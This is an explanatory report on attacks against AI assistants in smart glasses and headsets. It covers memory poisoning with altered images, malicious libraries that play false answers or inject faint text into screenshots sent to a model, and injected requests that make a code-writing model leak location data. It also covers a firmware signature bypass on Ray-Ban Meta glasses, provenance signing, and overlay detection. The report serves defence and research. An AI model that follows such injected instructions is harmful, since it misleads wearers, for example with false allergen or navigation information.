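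Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, attacked this design with images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the software misread what they showed. In one version, the altered image replaced a genuine one that the user had already discussed with the assistant, and the assistant misremembered a real event. In the other, the image belonged to a new topic, so nothing in memory could contradict it. The attacks succeeded 61.6% and 58.4% of the time across five memory systems. The researchers describe an assistant that wrongly remembers a meal as free of an allergen and later gives dangerous advice.

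The attacker must alter the image before the assistant stores it, but needs no access to the model, the memory or the user's text. A malicious software library between the camera and the assistant could make the change. The alterations are tiny differences in a digital file, and there is no evidence that a printed picture in front of the camera would have the same effect. The tests used general-purpose assistants, and a limited search found no equivalent experiment on glasses or other wearables.

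In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), memory attacks on two AI agents succeeded about half the time on average, and defences against planted instructions gave only partial protection. The agents were more vulnerable the more readily they wrote to and read from memory, so an assistant that saves every scene automatically would probably be at greater risk than one that asks first.

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends letting wearers see why the assistant stored something, correct it, or refuse to have it stored. Anything the assistant derived from a false entry also has to be corrected. If it has concluded from a falsified photo that a café is safe for someone with a nut allergy, deleting the photo will not remove that conclusion. The survey also suggests keeping the original images as evidence so that the wearer can check where a memory came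 from, but the glasses or their cloud service would then have to keep more of the private footage that wearers are already worried about.

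## Software on the device that changes what the AI sees

A malicious program on a headset can change what the AI sees, or replace its answer, even when every sensor works correctly. Zhang and colleagues showed how a malicious software library could do this inside an otherwise legitimate headset app. A year later, a security researcher ran her own program on Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

### A malicious library in an honest app

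Developers often build headset apps in Unity, a game engine, and save time by adding libraries from its asset store or from the code-sharing site GitHub. The malicious library that Zhang and colleagues describe can use only what the app and the headset's software make available to every component.

A library still has a lot of power, because the components of a Unity app share one virtual scene. A web browser can confine another company's advertisement to a frame, where it cannot read or change the rest of the page, but current headset game engines often have no such barrier. A library can inspect the scene, add its own objects to it and listen for events, which are messages that notify the app's components when something happens, such as a hand gesture. All three library attacks below depend on this sharing.

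### An answer that plays over the real one

The first attack used QuestCameraKit, a set of templates for apps that use the cameras of the Meta Quest 3. The researchers describe the kit as Meta's, although their reference credits an individual developer. An app built with it answers a question in four steps:

1. The wearer makes a hand gesture and asks a question aloud, which software converts to text.
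2. About a second later, the headset takes a picture. The delay gives the wearer time to move their hand out of view.
3. The app sends the text and picture to GPT-4o.
4. The headset reads the answer aloud.

The gesture is a public event, so the malicious library can detect when a question is coming. It sends a second query, timed so that its answer arrives slightly after the genuine answer. The app lets a new answer play over an earlier one, and the wearer mistakes the attacker's answer for the reply to their question.

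In the published examples, a wearer who asked for a description of the view instead heard a long story or an explanation of safety filters. A wearer looking for a door heard "Opposite to the left side", although the door was on the left. When one of the attacker's prompts asked for speech suggesting a dangerous action, GPT-4o refused. The refusal played over the real description, so the wearer heard no dangerous advice but still didn't get an answer.

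A filter that looks for planted text in the photograph would not stop this attack, because the attack changes neither the photograph nor the wearer's question. But the attacker has to write the prompts in advance, so a convincing false answer requires a good guess about what the wearer will ask. The false answer also has to arrive at the right moment, and a cloud model's response time varies. The researchers give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the timing worked.

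An app could number its questions and play only the answer with the matching number. That would block a stray reply sent through the app's own speech system, but a library with direct access to the speaker could still play a recording over the answer, so the app would also have to control which components can produce sound.

### Faint text in a screenshot

The second attack changed the image the model received. XR-Objects, a Google research system for Android, recognises products in view and attaches a menu to each one, with details such as its name, price and calories. The software finds an object in the camera image and marks a rectangle around it. It then cuts that rectangle out of a screenshot and sends it to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which returns the details for the menu.

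The weakness is the screenshot, which contains the camera image and everything the app has drawn on top of it. The malicious library draws faint text over the whole view, and any text inside the rectangle goes to the model with the picture of the product. If the text has opacity α, the brightness of each pixel it covers becomes

*s* = (1 − α)*c* + α*w*,

where *c* is the brightness in the camera image and *w* is the brightness of the text. Suppose white text (255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255) has an opacity of 10% and covers a grey surface with a brightness of 100. The pixels change to about 116. A wearer might overlook such a small difference on a patterned package, but the model could still read the letters.

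Zhang and colleagues used such text to change the price of a drink to 9,999 dollars. In other examples, they changed a product's name, lowered its calorie count to 50, listed it as allergen-free on the menu, or had an expired product described as safe to eat. They could also make the model return no details. A wearer would probably question a 9,999-dollar drink, but someone with a nut allergy might have no reason to doubt the allergen information.

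A library that can draw over the whole view could also cover the menu with a false one. An attacker who changes the model's input instead doesn't have to imitate the menu's design or track each product as the wearer moves, because the legitimate app displays the false information in its usual place and format. The app may also use that information to choose which actions the menu offers. The researchers describe the text as visually subtle, but they did not test whether people noticed it, and they again report no success rate.

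Sending the model the original camera frame instead of a screenshot would remove the injected text. A developer who needs the screenshot, for example to let wearers ask about virtual objects, could subtract the camera frame from it. In the example above, the difference is about 16 wherever there is text and zero elsewhere, so even faint letters stand out. The researchers also recommend marking which parts of the picture are virtual, masking virtual text, or sending a structured description of the scene along with the pixels. The description would need its own check, because a malicious library could put an instruction in the name of a virtual object. None of these measures would stop a sticker on the real package, because it appears in the camera frame too.

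### When the model writes the app's code

In another attack, the researchers used a malicious library to change a request before it reached the model. They tested it on LLMR, a Microsoft research system that creates virtual objects on request and runs on the HoloLens 2. One language model plans the work, others choose the necessary skills and describe the current scene, and another, called the Builder, writes Unity code. A final model, the Inspector, helps correct compiler errors.

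The Builder reads its instructions from a text field that any component can change. When the wearer asked for a sphere, the library added a request of its own. In some examples, the resulting code covered the sphere with a large cube, placed an invisible cube in front of the wearer to block their hand gestures, or deleted every other object in the scene. In others, it read out the wearer's location or the headset's motion data. If several people shared the scene, such code could pass the data to another user by attaching it to a shared object.

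All of the attacks got past the Inspector. This is unsurprising, because the Inspector is designed to fix code that does not compile, and malicious code can compile.

Zhang and colleagues then tried GPT-5 as a detector on 14 malicious instructions and the resulting code. One prompt asked whether the code contained any of five kinds of attack, and another asked the same about the instruction. Each check flagged four of the 14 cases. Together they flagged six, leaving eight that neither flagged.

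Six out of 14 is 43%, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%. The trial also included no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 distinguished malicious code from normal code. A detector that flagged 43% of all code at random would have scored equally well.

The checks were weakest against code that changed the app's behaviour or leaked data. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-5 had seen too little headset code in training. Detection is also difficult because the same code can be harmless in one app and malicious in another. A navigation app has to read the wearer's location, and games often use invisible objects to detect collisions. A better detector might compare the code with the wearer's request, since an app asked to show a bouncing sphere doesn't need the wearer's location. The system could also block access to location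 and motion data unless the request needs it, which would protect that data even if the detector missed the attack.

### Separating the components

The researchers mainly recommend making the events and fields involved in a query private, so that other components cannot listen to them or change them. This would have blocked the routes they used on QuestCameraKit and LLMR. But in C#, the language Unity uses, "private" mainly keeps developers from using another component's data by mistake, and code in the same running program can often get around it.

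A stronger form of isolation is to run the library as a separate program with its own memory and permissions. The operating system then controls whether the library can read the camera, draw over the view or use the speaker. A library for displaying 3D models would need permission to draw objects, but not to learn when the wearer asks a question. But separate programs have to pass images and scene data to each other, which uses battery power and takes time, and the delay matters because a headset has to redraw its view many times a second.

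They also advise developers to keep system prompts secret and add defensive instructions to them. Their evidence is that attacks on QuestCameraKit, whose system prompt was private, were harder to devise than attacks on XR-Objects, whose prompt was public. But the two systems also used different models and the researchers attacked them in different ways, so the comparison does not show how much secrecy helped.

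The evidence for their advice to use the strongest available model is mixed. GPT-4o on the Quest 3 warned the wearer to remove metal objects before microwaving food, a hazard that Meta AI had missed, but both overlooked a phone among the dishes in a sink. In Li and colleagues' tests with printed text, larger models were often more vulnerable. Using a stronger model also would not prevent an attack that plays another answer over the model's.

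### An unapproved program on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Outside developers normally don't need to run software on Meta's glasses. Their apps run on the phone and receive data from the glasses' sensors, according to Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps to its Smart*. Meta's *Device Access Toolkit Integration* lists video streaming, photo capture and the microphones among the features these apps can use. The Meta AI app on the phone installs a helper app on the glasses to support the connection.

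In *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses*, the vulnerability researcher pamoutaf (2026) reports that she could replace this helper with a program of her own. Firmware up to and including version 126 did not check whether the helper came from Meta.

Devices usually make that check with a digital signature. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the program file, and the device verifies it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can produce a valid new one without the secret key. The glasses lacked this check, so they accepted whatever the phone sent them.

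The replacement program gave the researcher a command line on the glasses, which she reached from the phone over a wireless link. The glasses had no screen to show whether her code was running, so she made the code beep. After about five days she lost access, and firmware 127 began to verify the helper's signature. She was unsure whether Meta had noticed her activity.

She then found a second way to bypass the safeguards. According to Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, the phone passed the glasses a configuration file containing the setting that turned the new signature check on or off. The glasses checked the file's format but not whether anyone had altered it, so a tiny change to the file switched the signature check off. To prevent this, Meta would have to sign the configuration file as well, or build the check into the firmware with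 no setting to disable it.

The researcher reported her findings to Meta and accepted a reward after disputing the amount. The second bypass also seems to be patched now, according to Cybernews' *Watch Me*.

### What she could and could not have changed

The researcher did not falsify the camera feed, and Arntz notes that she did not demonstrate the theft of any recordings. Her program had only the permissions of an ordinary app. The glasses run a version of Android, which normally keeps each app away from other apps' files and the system software. She was looking for a way to gain higher privileges when she lost access.

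An ordinary app that took the helper's place might still be able to send false images to an outside developer's phone app, even if it could not read the camera itself. It would have to imitate the real helper well enough, which would take some work. Meta's sample app was written to work with the real helper and kept closing the connection until the researcher altered the sample app.

Meta's own assistant is probably harder to reach, because it is part of the system and has no obvious need for a helper meant for outside developers. An attacker would presumably need higher privileges or a second flaw to change the photo that Meta AI receives. No published test on these glasses has shown either.

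The attacker must also control the phone paired with the glasses. Someone who controls the wearer's own phone may not need to attack the glasses, since the Meta AI app on that phone already handles photos and answers. The flaw would matter more if an attacker could borrow the glasses, pair them with another phone, install a program and give them back. That would work only if the program survived when the owner paired the glasses with their own phone again, and it is not known whether it would.

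Signing would not have stopped the malicious library in the headset app, because a developer who unknowingly includes such a library signs the finished app with the library inside it. A valid signature proves who published the app and that nobody has changed it since, but not that every part of it is safe. Isolation limits the damage from a malicious component in a genuine app.

### Connections from strangers nearby

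Some glasses may be accessible to people who control neither the glasses nor the phone. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published tests of six models, priced from under €100 to more than €500. Someone nearby could connect to several of them without permission, view recordings or operate the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice*. The authority did not name the models, so its results do not show whether cheaper glasses were worse. Arntz, who works for the security company Malwarebytes, calls some cheaper glasses "a security disaster", referring to findings the company published in September.

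A stranger who took over the glasses' camera could choose when to take a picture, but the picture would still show the real scene. If the phone also fails to check which device it is connected to, a stranger's device might pose as the glasses and send false pictures. The reported Dutch findings do not include such an attack.

An authenticated link prevents both. When the owner first pairs the glasses and phone, the devices agree on a secret key. Each later message carries a short code calculated from the key and the message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. Numbering the messages stops an attacker from resending a recorded one. Authentication would not have kept out pamoutaf, whose phone was properly paired. Glasses therefore need to verify Meta's signature on software and settings even when these arrive from a trusted phone.

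The Dutch authority also found a dangerous mistake that involved no attack. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair of AI camera glasses repeatedly reported that an ambulance was on its way although nobody had called one, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. That includes smart glasses, headsets, their commercial apps, and the manufacturer's cloud services that the product needs to work. It exempts medical devices, which have their own legislation.

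The act requires manufacturers to protect data, commands, "programs and configuration" against changes the user has not authorised. Of these, pamoutaf altered the last two, first the helper program and then the file that controlled the signature check. Manufacturers must also prevent unauthorised access, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must take care that components from other companies do not make the product insecure. This duty would apply to a developer who adds an unfamiliar library to a commercial headset app.

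The provision's reference to the user's authorisation is relevant to a dispute that followed the Ray-Ban research. Cybernews reports that many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News thought owners should be free to run their own code, while others argued that the firmware is the main thing that keeps smart glasses from becoming spying tools. An owner who knowingly installs a program has arguably authorised the change, so the provision does not clearly require manufacturers to prevent owners from installing their own software.

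Most manufacturers may assess their own products' compliance. Makers of wearables that monitor health or are intended for children may do so only if they fully apply recognised standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific about attacks on AI but applies to fewer devices. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. A wearable could be high-risk if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate workers, or if its AI were a safety component of a medical device or protective equipment that needs outside assessment. Glasses that translate menus or describe products would probably not be high-risk, even though a false allergen statement could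 injure the wearer.

The duties start at different times. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the postponed dates for high-risk AI.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Meet the security requirements | 11 December 2027 |
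| AI Act, Article 15 | Protect AI in listed high-risk uses, such as monitoring workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Protect high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The reporting duty already covers glasses on the market. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw without the owner's permission. Research on a borrowed pair with the owner's consent would not trigger this duty.

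The Dutch authority can fine companies for unlawful use of personal data but cannot ban the glasses, according to UNN's *The regulator in the Netherlands urged people not to buy AI-powered smart*. Product-safety bodies make that decision, although the authority expects wider powers under the AI Act. Glasses that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027 do not have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

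## Signing sensor data at the source

Ray-Ban Meta glasses ran an unapproved program because they did not check its digital signature. Provenance signing attaches the same kind of signature to sensor data, such as the pictures that glasses take, to show which device produced the data and that nobody has changed it since. A phone or cloud service can then reject a picture that a malicious app altered or a stranger's device sent.

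### From the camera to the model

A signed picture would typically go through these steps before a VLM uses it:

1. During manufacture, a protected chip in the glasses creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip, so other software can request a signature but cannot copy the key.
2. The camera takes a picture. The glasses calculate a hash of the picture, the time, the device's details and a frame number. A hash is a short code, often 256 bits long, that comes out completely different if a single pixel changes.
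3. The chip signs the hash with the secret key.
4. The glasses send the picture and its data with the signature and a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine pair of its glasses. A higher authority vouches for the manufacturer in a second certificate. This certificate chain ends with an authority that the receiver already trusts.
5. The phone or cloud recalculates the hash from what it received. It checks the signature and every certificate in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked one. The picture goes to the model only if all the checks succeed.

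A valid signature does not show that a picture is recent, so an attacker could resend yesterday's picture of an empty road. The cloud can prevent this by sending a new random number with each request, which the glasses must include in the hash. The device's own clock is weaker evidence of when a picture was taken, because the owner can change it. Sony, which makes cameras that sign their pictures, also records the time from a server.

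If software shrinks or compresses the picture after the chip has signed it, the hash no longer matches. If the glasses sign the picture after this processing instead, malicious software might alter it first and get a valid signature for the altered version. Whatever processes the picture before signing therefore needs as much protection as the signing key.

### Signing 30 frames a second

A question about one photograph needs only one signature, but a headset or a live AI session produces a continuous stream. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign a frame, signing every frame delays each one by 5 milliseconds and keeps the chip busy for 150 milliseconds of every second. A chip that took 40 milliseconds could not sign frames as fast as they arrive.

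Chaining the hashes reduces the work. The hash for frame *i* also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, frame *i*, time *i*),

where *H* is the hash function. The chip signs only *h*₃₀, which depends on all 30 frames, so it works for 5 milliseconds a second.

The receiver cannot check the first frame until the thirtieth arrives 0.97 seconds later. By then, a wearer walking at 1.4 metres per second has gone about 1.4 metres. A headset that waited for the check would draw its arrow far too late, and one that didn't wait could detect an attack only after the wearer had seen the result.

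Losing one frame also makes all 30 impossible to check. If frame 17 goes missing, for example, the receiver cannot calculate *h*₁₇ or any later hash. If 1% of frames go missing at random, the chance that all 30 arrive is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly a quarter of all one-second groups would fail even without an attack. With a signature on each frame, only the missing frames would be lost.

The glasses could avoid this by sending a list of the 30 frame hashes under the one signature. At 32 bytes each, the hashes add only 960 bytes a second. The receiver can check every frame that arrives, but the delay remains.

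A temporary key also removes most of the delay. At the start of the session, the chip signs a message that authenticates the key. The glasses then use the key to calculate a short code for each frame, which takes far less time than a signature. Anyone who can check a code can also create one, so the code would not be proof to an outsider. This matters little if the manufacturer's cloud is the only receiver, and the arrangement looks like the best fit for live use.

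Numbering the frames would help against the attack by Chandio and colleagues, in which a malicious app removed camera frames to make the scenery appear to pass faster. The receiver would detect gaps in the numbering, provided the glasses protected the frames before the app could reach them.

### How a Nikon camera signed a forged picture

On 27 August 2025, a firmware update made the Z6III the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which lets the camera sign its pictures. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need their work to be trusted. The service follows Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching a signed history to photographs, videos and other files. C2PA (2025) describes use of the standard as optional.

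Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The camera can combine a new exposure with a picture already on its memory card. It did not check where the stored picture came from, and it signed the combination as a picture it had taken. Because Horshack's new exposure was completely black, the result was the stored picture with a valid signature.

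Nikon confirmed a problem and suspended the Z6III's C2PA service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Without breaking the cryptography, Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature correctly showed that a genuine Z6III had produced the file, but the camera's software had accepted a picture from elsewhere.

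About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon emailed users who had registered for the service to tell them that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email.

Genuine photographs therefore lost their proof of origin along with the forged ones. A certificate covers everything a camera signs with its key, and the signature on the forged pug image looked the same as one on a real news photograph. Anyone who needed to establish where a genuine photograph came from would have to find other evidence.

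Revocation was also slow to take effect. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they reconnected to Nikon's cloud, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's forgeries. Turning on the check made them reject the forgeries, but it would also reject the honest photographs. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change the default.

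A limited search found no statement by C2PA about the case, and no notice that Nikon had resumed the service.

According to C2PA, time-stamps from a trusted outside service allow revocation to cover only some signatures. For example, if a thief copied a key on 10 September, photographs with earlier time-stamps could stay valid. Time-stamps would not have kept the Nikon photographs valid, because the flaw was in the firmware from the day of its release.

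The weakness in revocation extended beyond Nikon. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard and several verification tools. Tools that followed the standard accepted signatures made with certificates already known to be compromised, and different tools gave different results for the same material. Attackers could also alter time-stamps or change the parts of a file that the hash leaves out. The hash has to leave out at least the signature, which is stored in the file and cannot cover itself. Version 2.3 and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of the fixes the researchers suggested.

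Most wearers of smart glasses would lose no archive if the glasses' certificates were revoked, because a live frame has no use after a few seconds. But if the cloud then rejected every frame from the affected glasses, a blind wearer would get no descriptions until the manufacturer supplied new firmware and certificates. If the cloud kept accepting the frames, it would accept forged ones too. Signed photographs in a shared map would lose their proof of origin, as Nikon's did, and the map's operator would have to decide whether to delete genuine contributions.

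### Where to put the signature

C2PA designed its standard for published media, which may circulate among strangers for years. A frame from smart glasses usually goes to one company's servers and is needed immediately. Version 2.3 of the standard covers live video, but C2PA (2026) describes this as a feature for broadcasting and streaming.

Streaming services divide video into segments of one to ten seconds, according to Irdeto, a company that sells video security. At 30 frames a second, a segment holds 30 to 300 frames. The standard offers two ways to sign segments. In one, every segment carries a complete signed record. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* explains the other, in which the first segment carries the record and introduces temporary keys, and each later segment carries only a small signature made with one of those keys. Segments also have sequence numbers, according to C2PA's specification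 (2026), so a receiver can notice if one is missing.

In a test reported in Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party, the C2PA bouncer* (2026), the second method added 0.56% to the data. In earlier work, the first method added about 5% with low-quality video. Both methods would still be too slow for a navigation arrow, because the receiver has to wait for a whole segment before checking any of it.

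The *MIPI Camera Security Framework* protects image data on its way from a camera's sensor to the processor. It comes from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for connecting components in phones and other devices. The sensor and processor first confirm each other's identity. The sensor then adds an integrity tag to its data, a short code that depends on a secret key. An attacker who changes the data could recalculate an ordinary checksum, which is meant to catch accidental errors, but cannot calculate a matching tag without the key.

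The link also numbers its frames so that the processor can detect lost or repeated ones. According to MIPI Alliance, manufacturers can choose a level of protection that fits their limits on processing, heat and power. This would be useful in glasses with a small battery. MIPI Alliance also describes a newer part of the framework that protects the commands that control the sensor.

Integrity tags should expose radio interference that corrupts image data in a camera's cable, because the corrupted data would no longer match the tag. They would not restore the picture, so the attacker could still blind the camera. The tags would not detect interference that reached the sensor's circuits before the sensor calculated the tag. The framework was designed for cars, but MIPI Alliance says it can also protect other devices that use the same type of camera link.

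Early research on trusted sensors focused on a different attacker, the device's owner. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2010) addresses owners who falsify their own data, for example by faking a location or altering a photograph. People who feed false positions into a shared map are attackers of this kind. A year earlier, *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, by Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, had proposed protected hardware for similar reasons.

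Saroiu and Wolman proposed two designs. The first runs the software that reads the sensors in an environment separate from ordinary apps and uses a trusted platform module, a security chip that stores keys and signs data. The chip is the only new hardware this design needs. The second design builds the signing into the sensor itself. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, a later paper by Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, covers the tools that app developers would need to use trusted readings from cameras, microphones and GPS receivers.

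The table compares the four arrangements as they might work on glasses.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | A finished photo or video segment | Anyone with the file | Software can alter the picture before signing |
| Protected sensor link | Data between the sensor and processor | The processor | Software can alter the picture after the check |
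| Security chip and separate software | A reading once the software has received it | Anyone who trusts the chip's certificate | Someone can tamper with the link from the sensor |
| Signing inside the sensor | A reading as it leaves the sensor | Anyone who trusts the sensor's certificate | Resizing or compression breaks the signature |

A device could combine a protected link with a later signature. Its processor would check the sensor's tag, prepare the picture in protected software and sign the result for the cloud. It is unclear whether any smart glasses or headsets on sale sign the frames their assistants use.

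### A valid photograph of a false sign

Suppose an attacker tapes a forged exit sign to a corridor wall, and someone wearing glasses that sign their pictures asks for the way out. The hash matches because nobody has changed the picture. The certificate belongs to a genuine pair of glasses, and the time and random number are correct. The picture passes every check, and the model sends the wearer the wrong way.

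The same would have happened with all of the 200-plus photographs in Li and colleagues' tests of printed text. Signing may even increase the danger if the glasses label a picture "verified", because the wearer could think the sign in it is genuine. The World Privacy Forum points out in a report on C2PA that the standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

Signing does not protect against sensor spoofing either. When sound shakes the mass inside an accelerometer, the chip measures that movement and would sign the false reading just as it would a true one. A camera would likewise sign an image containing glare from an attacker's lamp.

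Signing sensor data at the source could stop some of the map poisoning that Slocum and colleagues demonstrated. If a signature covered both a photograph and its position, editing the position would invalidate the signature. To stop an app from supplying a false position before the picture is taken, the phone would also have to get the position from the GPS receiver without letting apps replace it. Fake satellite signals would still produce a false position with a valid signature.

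### Detecting a photographed screen

An attacker whose forged picture would fail the signature check can display it on a monitor and photograph it with a genuine camera. *Scoop*, a study of this "recapture" attack, describes it as effective against every provenance-based technique.

Sony says a signature alone cannot confirm that a picture is authentic, so its *Camera Authenticity Solution* also records depth data, which describes the three-dimensional shape of the scene. According to Alpha Universe, Sony's photography site, the camera's own image sensor captures this data, and the signature covers it. Sony's checking service uses the data to confirm that the camera photographed a real subject. TV Tech reported in *Key Components of Sony’s Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video* that the service now does this for video as well.

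Suppose a picture shows a street with a car 5 metres away and a house 30 metres away. If the camera is really in the street, its depth readings for the two will differ by 25 metres. If it is filming the picture on a monitor 60 centimetres wide from 1 metre away, the readings will range only from 1.00 metre at the middle of the screen to 1.04 metres at the sides, which indicates a flat surface rather than the deep scene in the picture. *Scoop* combines depth sensors with software that estimates depth from the picture itself, so a checker could look for this kind of contradiction.

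The contradiction matters because flatness alone does not prove that a scene is fake. Wearers often ask their glasses about menus, timetables and screens, which are all flat, so a system that rejected flat scenes would fail at some of its most useful tasks. Depth data cannot distinguish a forged exit sign from a real one, because both are flat, and it cannot detect a staged scene made of real objects.

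Depth readings can also be false, as Ishizue and colleagues showed with their infrared mirror. They recommended capturing colour and depth with the same sensor, which Sony seems to do, but they did not test Sony's system. An attacker might still project a picture onto a surface shaped to match it. That is impractical for a street but perhaps possible for a face or a small object.

Not all of Sony's authenticity cameras support depth detection, and many smart glasses have no depth sensor. A headset that already measures depth for its overlays could add a depth check more easily.

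### What a signature reveals about the wearer

If a pair of glasses signs every picture with the same key, anyone who sees two of them can tell that they came from the same device. The signatures could, for example, link a picture of the wearer's front door to one of an HIV clinic. The accompanying data can reveal more. According to C2PA, Content Credentials may record when, where and how someone made a picture.

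The manufacturer usually knows which account a question came from, so it learns little more from the signature. The risk is greater when pictures go to other companies, a shared map or the public. A signature can also make a leaked picture harder to deny. Meta's contractors saw people undressed in footage from its glasses, and proof that the images were real would hardly have helped those people.

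The simplest protection would be for the cloud to delete the signature and certificate after checking a frame and passing it to the model. The C2PA standard also lets people redact some of the information attached to a file. Neither step helps if the next recipient also needs to verify the picture.

A manufacturer could instead give the same key to a large batch of glasses. If 100,000 pairs share a key, a signature shows only that one of them took the picture. But a thief who extracts the key from a single pair can sign as any of them, and revoking the key affects all 100,000 wearers.

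Frequent key changes limit how many of a wearer's pictures can be linked by their signatures. A wearer who takes 50 pictures a day could use a new key for each, so that the signatures link none of them. Using one key a day requires far fewer certificates but links that day's pictures to each other. The company that issues the certificates might still be able to link all the pictures, unless it checks that the glasses are genuine without recording which key it certified for which pair.

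Group signatures let a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. Early work on trusted sensors also covered privacy, and the patent that Saroiu and Wolman filed in 2010 includes protocols to protect it.

Stronger anonymity makes it harder to exclude one dishonest device. If a map operator cannot tell which contributor signed a photograph, it cannot easily find the other photographs from the same person. Some group signatures let a designated authority reveal the signer, but wearers then have to trust that authority. Wearers could switch signing off, but the World Privacy Forum notes that the absence of C2PA data can count against a picture.

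## Detecting misleading overlays, and what wearers notice

A signature can show that a camera picture is genuine, but a headset draws its overlays after the camera has taken the picture. In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) demonstrated misleading overlays on a model city built on a corkboard 90 centimetres long. Visitors wore a Meta Quest 3 and drove a remote-controlled toy car to buildings the researchers named. The headset covered the hospital's sign with "hotel" and the hotel's sign with "clinic". It also added false stop signs, U-turn signs and concrete roadblocks.

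In a pilot with three people, two did not realise that the text was false, and drove to the hospital when asked to drive to the hotel. Three people are too few to estimate how often this would happen. A toy building also offers few other clues, whereas a real hospital has ambulances outside. The Duke University researchers planned a full user study.

They had already published a detector for such attacks, VIM-Sense, in July 2025. VIM stands for visual information manipulation, their term for virtual content that changes the meaning of a real scene.

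### How VIM-Sense compares two views

Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, describe a check that works in five steps:

1. The system collects two pictures of the same moment: the camera picture without virtual content, and the combined view that the wearer sees.
2. Text-recognition software reads the words in both pictures.
3. The system inserts both sets of words into a prompt and sends it to a VLM in the cloud, together with the pictures.
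4. The prompt asks the VLM to describe the real scene, describe the virtual content, and consider whether that content alters any real information. It then asks whether the result could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm.
5. Software searches the VLM's reply for the last "yes" or "no" and treats it as the verdict.

Suppose an overlay turns the 3 on a motorway exit sign into an 8. Text recognition returns "Exit 3" for the picture without the overlay and "Exit 8" for the picture with it. This difference helps the VLM detect a change of a few pixels.

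To test the system, the researchers made a dataset called AR-VIM, which contains 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. They recorded 145 pairs in real places with a Quest 3. For the other 307, they used a phone to film images on a monitor, with photographs from the web and some AI-generated images as backgrounds. An attack appears in 241 pairs. The other 211 contain harmless virtual content, which often closely imitates an attack. In one scene, the attack changes the allergy warning "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk", and the harmless version changes it to "nut ingredients".

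The dataset covers seven kinds of manipulation, which replace, hide or add either text or a visual pattern such as an arrow. The table gives the accuracy of VIM-Sense with GPT-4o as its VLM.

| Manipulation | Example | Video pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | Exit 3 becomes exit 8 | 64 | 85.94% |
| Replace a phrase | "Nuts" becomes "milk" in an allergy warning | 62 | 95.16% |
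| Hide a phrase | A white circle covers the number on a speed limit sign | 58 | 86.21% |
| Add a false phrase | Text invites drivers to park beside a no-parking sign | 80 | 92.50% |
| Replace a pattern | The arrow on a one-way sign points the other way | 67 | 92.54% |
| Hide a pattern | An overlay covers an electricity warning symbol | 59 | 91.53% |
| Add a false pattern | A U-turn sign appears on a road | 62 | 77.42% |
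| All | | 452 | 88.94% |

The system was weakest on added patterns, perhaps because a pattern such as a U-turn symbol may not contradict anything visible in the picture, whereas an added phrase can contradict a sign.

Most of the accuracy came from how the VLM was prompted. Without text recognition, GPT-4o still scored 86.95%, classifying only nine fewer pairs correctly. When the prompt just asked whether the view contained a manipulation, accuracy fell to 62.83%. Accuracy also depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.00% with the full system, and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 54.65%, hardly better than the 53.3% from calling every pair an attack. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better.

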